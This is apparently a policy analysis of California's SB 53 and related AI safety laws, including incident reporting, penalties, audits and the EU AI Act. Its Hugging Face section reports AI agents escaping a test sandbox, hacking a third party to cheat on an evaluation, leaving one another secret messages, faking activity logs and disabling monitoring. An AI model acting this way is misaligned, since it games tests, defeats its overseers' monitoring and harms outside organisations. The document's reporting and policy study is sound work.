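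Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and said the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher. In its own safety report, OpenAI conceded that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. So the critics seem to have the better reading. But that does not show that the model was dangerous, and a court might still accept that OpenAI had always meant the narrower rule, since a company that writes its own rule has an advantage in any argument about what it means.

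OpenAI gave its explanation in the model's safety report. If that explanation changed the rule rather than clarifying it, SB 53 required the company to publish a modified framework with a justification. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The dispute is partly a success for disclosure. Outsiders compared a promise with a release and found an apparent gap within a week, which readers of modern-slavery statements can rarely do. This was possible because OpenAI had tied a specific safeguard to a specific rating. The framework OpenAI published for SB 53 in May contains no such rule, so a similar release today would not breach that document in the same way. In July, Calvin raised a further complaint, reported by Fortune (2026), that a model OpenAI was using internally appeared to have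 reached the Preparedness Framework's "critical" cyber level.

Google faced a complaint about what counts as a new model. On 12 February 2026 it released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google had promised a fresh evaluation after any material increase in performance. It told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after the release, it published a report for a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher suspects that users had been using that model all along. This inference is hard for anyone outside Google to check under SB 53, because each developer defines when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

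A precise limit makes evasion easier to see but does not prevent it. In August 2025 xAI said it would not deploy a model with a dishonesty rate above 50% on a test called MASK. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released a coding model with a rate of 71.9% and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. SB 53 was not yet in force. If it had been, xAI would have had to defend that exception to the attorney general or write it into its published framework.

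### What a violation costs

Large frontier developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, if they fail to publish or send a required document, make a banned false statement, fail to report an incident or break their own framework. The penalty clause does not mention smaller developers, although they too must publish basic transparency reports and avoid false statements.

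In spring 2026 Gallagher put Anthropic's revenue at a rate of nearly $20 billion a year. At that rate, the company took in about $2.3 million an hour, or the maximum fine of $1 million every 26 minutes. Its securities filing of November 2026 reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter, which is about $7.7 million an hour, or $1 million every eight minutes. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold for a large developer, takes in $1 million in under 18 hours.

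The incentive is clearer when compliance means delaying a release. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue can follow its framework only by holding back a model for a week, and the delay costs it 1% of that week's revenue, or about $3.8 million. If it releases the model on time instead, the fine for one violation is at most $1 million. In the cost condition, L is too small for that fine alone to make compliance the less expensive choice, even if the state is certain to catch the violation (p = 1).

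The total fine could be higher because SB 53 does not explain how to count violations, and an attorney general might treat each missing safeguard, or each misleading statement about it, as a separate violation. A company publicly found to have broken its safety rules could also lose customers and staff, which is probably the larger threat for a developer that markets itself as trustworthy. SB 53's fine is small even compared with Britain's proposed penalties for failing to publish a modern-slavery statement, which could reach $200 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

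Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty. The Midas Project could take its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex to the press and to the attorney general, but SB 53 gave it no right to sue OpenAI. France's vigilance law does let unions take companies to court.

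## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: a test of incident reporting

SB 53 also requires AI developers to report serious incidents to the state. The first serious test of that duty came in July 2026, about six months after the law took effect. While OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack, the models escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They seem to have been looking for the answers to OpenAI's test. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for legislators, dates the hacking to between 9 and 13 July. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

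The legislature named AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among its concerns when it passed SB 53. But state officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report this intrusion, and the public learned about it in other ways.

### What a developer has to report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident as any one of four events:

| Event | What else must be true | Did the intrusion qualify? |
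|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them | Death or bodily injury results | No |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm results, on the scale of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage | No |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury results | No |
| A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring | It does so outside a test designed to elicit such deception, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

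A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, so anyone who copies them has the model. If foreign spies stole the weights of OpenAI's most capable model, OpenAI would not have to report the theft until it led to somebody's death or injury. (The definition in the law's whistleblower rules is a little wider, because it also counts thefts that lead to property damage.)

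A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The state's reporting form asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to.

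Because the 15 days run from discovery, a developer that monitors its models badly also gets more time to report. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's later lawsuit against the company. If OpenAI discovered the attack between 13 and 21 July, a report would have been due between 28 July and 5 August. Its public announcement came before 28 July, so the issue was not a missed deadline.

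### Why the state said the threshold was not met

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office told the site that the law does not aim to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents. Neither remark identifies which condition was missing, but most of the answer is clear from the definition. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. OpenAI's representative told the hearing that the company had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face's customer data, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), a transcript. Only the deception clause could still apply, and the Assembly's background paper left it out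 of its summary of the reporting duty.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined each part of the clause shortly after OpenAI's announcement. They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, since the models got around its restrictions to cheat on its test. But the models might also have used every means available without trying to hide anything, and the public facts did not show which was true.

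The intrusion also had to happen outside a test designed to produce the behaviour. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* argues that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill on a set task, not to see whether its models would deceive it or attack a real company. Their reading fits the statute better, because the exclusion covers tests designed to elicit "this behavior", which means deceiving the developer.

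Arnold and Llerena thought the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk was the hardest to satisfy. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities could raise the risk of catastrophe a little, and an intrusion that injured nobody is far less serious than one that kills 50 people.

On 26 August, 16 days after Snow gave the state's view, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published much better evidence about deception from an investigation it had carried out with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents (copies of the models working on their own) had found a way to leave one another secret messages, about 700 had joined the attack, and some had faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs that the developer relies on is surely a "deceptive technique".

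The state's conclusion is therefore hard to defend on the ground that nobody was deceived. It depends mostly on the question of catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines to include cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The intrusion involved both, but on a much smaller scale than the definition requires. Whether a small attack shows an increased risk of a very large one is a matter of judgement, and an official could reasonably have decided that this one did.

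In practice the developer makes that judgement first, and it has an obvious reason to decide against reporting. Arnold and Llerena add that the test is circular, because determining whether a model was deceptive, or whether an incident points to a greater danger, often requires the kind of information that a report is supposed to provide.

A later disclosure may fit the clause better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If the agents did so deceptively during ordinary work, the exclusion for tests would not apply, and OpenAI's best argument would again be that the risk of catastrophe had not materially increased. Incident reports are confidential, so the public cannot find out whether OpenAI filed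 one.

State senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, the vetoed bill, would have covered the intrusion. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits. Wiener was running for Congress and had an interest in being proved right, but auditors would plausibly have asked about the test environment before July, though nobody can know whether they would have found the weakness.

### How the facts came out

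The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that neither the Hugging Face intrusion nor the similar incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed soon afterwards triggered SB 53. The table below lists the main disclosures. Most dates come from the Assembly's background paper, Mission Local and a letter from Texas congressman Greg Casar's office, and the last row comes from the attorney general's complaint.

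| Date in 2026 | What the public learned | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Someone had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI's models were responsible | OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic's models had entered three organisations' systems during tests | Anthropic |
| 4 August | Agents running on an OpenAI model had taken two unsanctioned actions involving real outside accounts | UK AI Security Institute |
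| 26 August | How the agents in the July attack had behaved | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research |
| Early September | OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May | Reuters |
| 16 November | OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing | California's attorney general |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help, and disclosed it publicly five days before OpenAI came forward. OpenAI deserves some credit for identifying its own models as the attackers. But its announcement is weak evidence that developers will volunteer bad news, since another company was already investigating the break-in and might have traced it to OpenAI. The May incident involving the German website is a better test of what happens without that pressure, and OpenAI had not disclosed it when Reuters reported it about four months later.

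OpenAI's announcement did help a competitor find problems of its own. Kyla Guru, a policy manager at Anthropic, told the August hearing that the announcement had prompted Anthropic to review about 141,000 logs of its own tests, where it found three intrusions. An outside contractor had mistakenly left Anthropic's models connected to the internet, so they had not broken out of anything, although the models had been instructed that they had no access. Anthropic stopped the tests, told the affected organisations and began building monitoring for future tests with internet access.

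This is the clearest case so far of an AI disclosure changing another company's conduct, and it depended on the disclosure being public. If OpenAI had reported the same facts confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic might not have checked its logs. Guru said one of the models in Anthropic's incidents was below the frontier. SB 53 only encourages reports about such models, so the duty to report would not have covered that model's part in the incidents even if somebody had been hurt.

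OpenAI's first announcement left out a great deal. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes pressure from within the industry, and OpenAI responded by promising a technical report but gave no date. The report, published on 26 August, is 38 pages long according to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026). The security company CrowdStrike advised on the investigation. This is far more than the short statement that SB 53 would have required.

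But OpenAI also decided what the outside investigators could look at. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They agreed not to examine whether the company's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report is therefore good evidence about the agents but not much evidence about the company's management. Nathan Calvin of Encode praised the investigation but said there was still "an open question of what OpenAI knew and when".

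On 10 August, dozens of members of Congress, led by Greg Casar, also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) said on 2 September that neither company had met the request. Casar told OpenAI that its response was "insufficient" because the company had not released the logs.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had stronger powers than the members of Congress who wrote those letters, and he opened an investigation and issued subpoenas. According to the complaint, which gives only one side of the dispute, OpenAI answered them mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. Still, the figure of more than 80 losses of control became public only through this investigation. It probably includes some minor events, but the public had previously heard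 of only a handful of incidents.

### Who would have read a report

If OpenAI had filed a report on the intrusion, the public could not have obtained it through a public-records request, because such reports are exempt. California's Office of Emergency Services also promises confidentiality on the web page where developers and members of the public can submit reports (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). The office or the attorney general may send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. Even lawmakers' copies may be redacted, as CalMatters (2025) pointed out before the law took effect.

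The legislature's reason for secrecy was that publishing a report could endanger the public or hinder the response to an incident. That reason is sensible while a weakness is unfixed, but much less convincing a year later, when the developer has fixed it and other companies could still learn from the incident.

From 1 January 2027 the office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. It must anonymise and combine the information and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. The attorney general must produce a similar report on whistleblowers' complaints. The reporting page doesn't show how many incidents have been reported so far, so the first count may come in the first yearly report.

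A combined figure will be of limited use. If the office reports that developers had three incidents in a year, a bank choosing an AI supplier will not know which developers to avoid, and a safety researcher will not know what went wrong. A low number will also be hard to interpret. Zero could mean that nothing serious happened, that developers did not notice what happened, or that they read the definition narrowly. After the summer of 2026, a narrow reading seems at least as likely as a year without serious incidents.

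Anonymity also has some advantages. As with forced labour, the company that searches hardest finds the most cases, so a public table of names would have made Anthropic look worse for having searched. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise reports partly for this reason, together with a much lower reporting threshold, enough detail to be useful, and powers for officials to investigate further. California has adopted the confidentiality but not the other three measures.

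Officials cannot easily change the definition either. The legislature would have to pass an amendment to add new kinds of incident. A spokesperson for Governor Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, not to that of a critical safety incident. The Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule, but it has no power under the law to add new kinds of incident.

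### What breach notification has achieved

KQED contrasts SB 53 with California's data breach law, which requires hacked companies to disclose what happened. Other states later passed similar laws at different times. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) uses these differences in timing to compare changes in identity theft between states that had a law and states that did not yet have one. Based on reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, it estimates that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%.

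That is evidence of reduced harm, but the effect is small. Corporate breaches accounted for up to 35% of known identity thefts, so a 6.1% fall in those thefts would reduce all identity theft by at most about 2% (0.35 × 6.1%). The true effect could be somewhat larger, because people who receive a warning letter may be more likely to notice and report a theft, which would raise the recorded figures.

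Breach notices have two features that incident reports under SB 53 lack. A company generally has to send one when someone steals personal data, even without proof that anyone has lost money. The notice also goes to the person at risk, who can freeze their credit or watch their bank account right away. Under SB 53, the developer reports to a state office and does not have to tell the victim. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion and OpenAI had found it, SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to warn Hugging Face.

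The comparison also suggests that the benefits of better reporting may be modest. Millions of people can respond to breach notices in simple ways, but the measured benefit was only a few percent. A warning that another company's AI agents might attack gives most businesses less to act on. Reports about AI incidents are probably more useful to other developers, as Anthropic's search of its logs shows, and to officials who can order changes.

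### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation after its own cybersecurity incident*, reports that on 21 August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. It had lobbied against SB 53 the year before.

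Both requests would add substantive standards to what is mainly a disclosure law. A developer could no longer comply just by reporting honestly that its monitoring was poor. By making these requests after its own incident, the company implied that reporting alone would not have been enough. OpenAI's representative had been more cautious at the hearing on 10 August. When legislators asked about SB 53, he said the company supported rules on reporting serious incidents but could not yet say how the law would classify this one.

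Quiroz-Gutierrez raises the possibility that OpenAI's proposal is self-interested. OpenAI said that improving the security of its tests had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A law that imposed the same costs and delays on everyone would stop competitors from gaining on OpenAI while it made these improvements, and smaller companies would find the costs harder to bear. The executive Darren Kimura, whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, made a similar point. But firms that spend money on precautions often want competitors to have to do the same, as British companies did when they asked for tougher modern-slavery rules. OpenAI's proposal can still be a good one even if it is self-interested, and it addresses what went wrong in July.

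OpenAI also changed its conduct. It told the hearing that it had stopped the tests, secured the experimental model and redesigned its testing environment. In August it said that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached a critical safety threshold for cyberattacks, and that it had paused some internal work on the model until it could add stronger controls. A published framework may have helped by giving the company a threshold to apply, but the break-in and bad publicity a few weeks earlier probably explain more of the decision to pause. Most of the evidence for these changes comes from OpenAI.

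### The attorney general's lawsuit

On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The complaint alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards, removed protections while testing them, and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight. Bonta argues that this conduct makes the company a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers or obstructs the whole community. Boone reports that the attorney general wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

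The complaint's first page cites California's unfair competition law, which customers had used against Nestlé over cat food, and a section of the civil code on public nuisances. It does not cite SB 53, and the opening allegations do not mention it either. The detailed claims could still rely on a breach of SB 53, because the unfair competition law also covers business practices that violate other statutes. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which could violate SB 53 if those policies formed part of its published framework. But the attorney general has not presented the case as an enforcement of SB 53.

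One likely reason is the difference in remedies. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, whereas a public nuisance claim can lead to a court order that changes how OpenAI tests its models. The state's own officials had also said that the intrusion was not reportable, which would make it awkward to bring a claim for failing to report it. The allegations about misleading assurances overlap with SB 53's ban on false statements, but under the older law the state does not have to show that the assurances concerned catastrophic risk.

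OpenAI could argue, as Nestlé successfully did, that the legislature has already decided what companies must disclose. SB 53 has a clause stating that its duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing remedies, but the customers suing Nestlé lost despite a similar clause in the supply-chain act. Bonta's case is stronger than theirs because it rests on what OpenAI did and the specific assurances it gave, rather than on its silence. Investigators can compare those assurances with the logs.

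OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the intrusion, publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening its safeguards and creating a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support his point that the problem is not unique to OpenAI, but they do not rebut the allegation that OpenAI missed warnings for weeks. The court will have to judge that allegation from internal records that neither SB 53 nor OpenAI's voluntary reports have made public.

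## Outside checks and standards added to disclosure in New York, Illinois, California and the EU

SB 53 lets large developers write their own safety rules, test their own models and make the initial decision on whether an accident is serious enough to report. Other legislatures have kept the requirement to publish a framework and added other measures. CSIS sees signs of a consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish frameworks, in the laws of California, New York and Illinois and in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The additions range from a shorter deadline for the same incident report to a regulator's power to take a model off the market. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

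| Measure | What it adds | Who does the checking | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Registration and faster incident reports | State officials | 1 January 2027 |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Certified verifiers that developers may hire, and a register of AI auditors | Private verifiers and auditors | Criteria for verifiers due by 1 May 2027, register by 2029 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | A compulsory yearly audit | Independent auditors | 2028 |
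| EU AI Act | A duty to assess and reduce systemic risk | The European Commission's AI Office | Duty since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California's November 2026 recommendations | State safety standards, compulsory testing and shutdown orders | Independent verifiers and the state | Proposals only |

### New York: a register and a 72-hour deadline

New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul approved it on condition that the legislature amend it. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the original bill differed markedly from California's law in its definitions, obligations and penalties, but the amendment signed in March 2026 brought the two into line. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) call the remaining differences "minor but meaningful" in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns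 With California*.

New York requires large developers to register. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has already opened. British officials do not know how many firms ignore section 54, partly because nobody has a list of the firms it covers. New York will have such a list, so a missing framework will be easy to spot. The gain is small, though, because so few companies build frontier models that most people in the industry could name them.

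New York's deadline matters more. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning about it, compared with 15 days in California, so officials may still have time to warn other companies. But the deadline applies only to incidents that meet the law's definition. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* found that the two laws have largely identical scope, so the Hugging Face intrusion would probably not have been reportable in New York either.

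A developer that breaks the New York law faces a fine of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Even the higher fine is small for the largest developers. New York also left out California's special protections for whistleblowers, which is a loss because only insiders can check most of the promises about safeguards in a developer's framework.

### California: verifiers that nobody has to hire

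In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws on outside assessors of AI systems. SB 813 lets the state certify independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that assess AI systems for safety risks. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems to register and sets standards for their independence and reporting. Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

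SB 813 gives developers a reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone later sues a company over harm from its AI, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" its liability. A company that passed a serious audit can use it to show the court that it took care, and the claimant can still argue that the auditor missed something. This is better than making a certificate a complete defence. That would bring California close to Edelman's last stage, where having the right structures counts as proof of compliance.

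The developers with the most to hide have the least reason to invite a verifier in, though this may not matter if customers start to ask why a company has no certificate. Hygiene scores in Los Angeles County rose even where restaurants could choose whether to display their grades. But the same inspectors graded every restaurant there on the same scale. If two verifiers test for different things, a bank cannot use their results to compare two AI suppliers.

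Moses says the auditors' register will start in 2029. An executive order Newsom signed in September 2026 sets an earlier deadline of 1 December 2027 for work that appears to concern the same law.

### Illinois: an audit of what?

Illinois went further on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), Illinois is the only American jurisdiction that requires developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. The law takes effect at the start of 2027. Large frontier developers must be audited annually from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

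An auditor could check whether a developer followed its own framework or whether its models are safe. Checking safety means running the models, trying to get round their safeguards and judging whether the remaining danger is tolerable. An audit of "safety practices" sounds much more like a check against the developer's framework, which is the obvious standard to use under a law modelled on SB 53.

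An audit of that kind would still be useful, because an auditor could verify the three sentences on safety mitigations in OpenAI's legal framework that ordinary readers have to take on trust. Not even an auditor could verify the other three, because they leave the judgement to OpenAI. A financial auditor, by contrast, compares a company's accounts with accounting standards that the company did not write.

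Compliance audits may also make frameworks vaguer. If a developer promises to run a particular test on every model, an auditor will notice if it skips a model, so the easiest way to avoid a bad report is to promise less.

In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares all three state laws, John Bailey views them more favourably. He argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, and that it holds developers to their safety commitments. This is a good argument against writing today's tests into a statute, but a weaker one for requiring only transparency, because several developers loosened their commitments while California was making them enforceable.

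### The EU: a duty to reduce the risk

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets the substantive standard that California left out. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks from the most capable models that could spread widely and seriously harm public health, safety or society. Providers must evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and keep their models secure. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and it does not exempt providers with low revenue.

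A provider that honestly reports a serious danger but does nothing to reduce it has therefore broken European law. The Act does not say how much risk may remain, and the word "mitigate" is about as vague as the "reasonable vigilance measures" in the French law on supply chains. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains the duty in more detail. The code is voluntary, but providers that don't follow it must show the AI Office in some other way that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

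Signatories promise to set in advance the level of risk they will accept and not to go ahead with a model that exceeds it. They must send the AI Office a report on each model. They must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found nobody qualified. Each provider sets its own limit, as under SB 53, but here a regulator can object to it.

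The code's incident rules are also broader than California's. A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, even if nobody is hurt. The Hugging Face intrusion would fit that description much better than it fits SB 53's, though it is debatable whether the duty covers an experimental model still in testing.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Office can demand documents, and if those are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk, and can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever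 is higher.

For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, a 3% fine is $600 million. Even a 1% chance of that fine is an expected loss of $6 million, more than the $3.8 million that the developer in the earlier example would save by breaking its framework.

It is unclear whether the Commission will impose fines of that size. The powers are four months old, and nobody can yet measure their effect on developers' conduct. The European system also depends less on public readers than the American laws do. Under the code, the full reports go to the AI Office, and providers publish summaries only where that is necessary to deal with the risk. If officials miss something in the full reports, journalists and rival engineers may not be able to catch it.

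### California's proposals for 2027

California Governor Gavin Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on 18 September 2026 after the summer's hacking incidents, asked officials to study four changes to the state's AI laws. The first would have independent verification organizations work inside the laboratories of all large frontier developers and audit them periodically. The second would have these organizations verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers must produce. The third would require developers to build a "kill switch" for frontier models, which a verifier would keep testing. The fourth would expand the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of events in which developers lose control of a model.

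The order gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to assess whether the ideas were feasible and likely to work. It did not change any of those laws. The agency consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies legal systems for AI, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office.

Under the resulting recommendations, which California published on 18 November, the state would set baseline standards for every AI company, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). This would significantly strengthen the order, which had contemplated verification under standards that a verification organization considered adequate, so a private body would have approved the standards it used. Companies would also have to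 undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. If California adopted these recommendations, its law would no longer be mainly about disclosure.

Officials could also order an immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency, and could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. A shutdown order would not stop copies of a model whose weights the public has downloaded or a spy has stolen, because the developer can switch off only the copies on its own servers.

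All of this needs legislation. Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on a bill, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Moses notes that Californian laws usually take effect the January after they pass, so a bill passed in 2027 would apply from 2028 unless two-thirds of legislators voted to treat it as urgent. The federal government could also challenge the law, because the Department of Justice has a task force that targets state AI laws.

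### What METR found inside Anthropic

The best evidence so far of what an outside checker can add comes from a check that no law required. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 covered its models up to 15 July. One danger it discussed was that AI would speed up AI research too much for safety work and oversight to keep pace. Anthropic gave METR, the nonprofit that had also investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, a private version of the report and a large amount of internal data.

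*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the wording of the two versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

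The public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, and Anthropic had a reason for leaning towards the lower side. But a reader would naturally have assumed the number was noticeably below 2, and nothing in the published text would have corrected that impression. Outside coverage only repeated the claim. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), for instance, told investors that the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast.

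The difference matters because Anthropic's own rules set a threshold at a doubling in the rate of improvement. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, under the July version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic reaches this threshold when it observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

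METR published a broader assessment on the same day. Most of the team judged that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They based this partly on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, which had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate. That estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

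Outsiders can score released models on the same benchmarks, but METR also had scores for models that Anthropic was using internally and had not released. Even careful reading would not have turned up those scores. Someone who looked only at public models could say that a single new model had jumped ahead while the underlying pace stayed the same. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the internal scores were decisive because they rule out that explanation.

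### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz reports that the redacted material included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration. This is a large gap because whether progress keeps speeding up depends heavily on those bottlenecks.

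The explanation is plausible. If the danger is that AI research moves too fast, publishing a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace could make things worse by helping competitors do the same. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider cannot tell how much of the redacted material serves each purpose. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

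Readers can at least tell where material was withheld. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a conclusion depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. SB 53 also requires developers to describe and justify redactions in their own documents, but it does not require an outsider to see the full text.

METR's information was also incomplete. It worked from records and interviews, Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Its review is therefore a strong check on what Anthropic told the public about its data, but a weaker check on the data itself.

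It is uncertain whether METR's reviews affected Anthropic's conduct. In a securities filing in early November, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. On 10 November, five days after the reviews appeared, it said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, not on METR's findings, and it had a separate reason to be candid because investors can sue over a misleading filing. The evidence that reviews change documents is clearer. When METR (2026) reviewed the same part of Anthropic's February report, it expected the company to revise the public version along the lines described in METR's updated review.

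Anthropic deserves credit for allowing all this. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a separate post on the August report, Mowshowitz observes that the company revealed a good deal of alarming information it did not have to disclose. But because the check is voluntary, the developers who most need a visit from METR can decline one.

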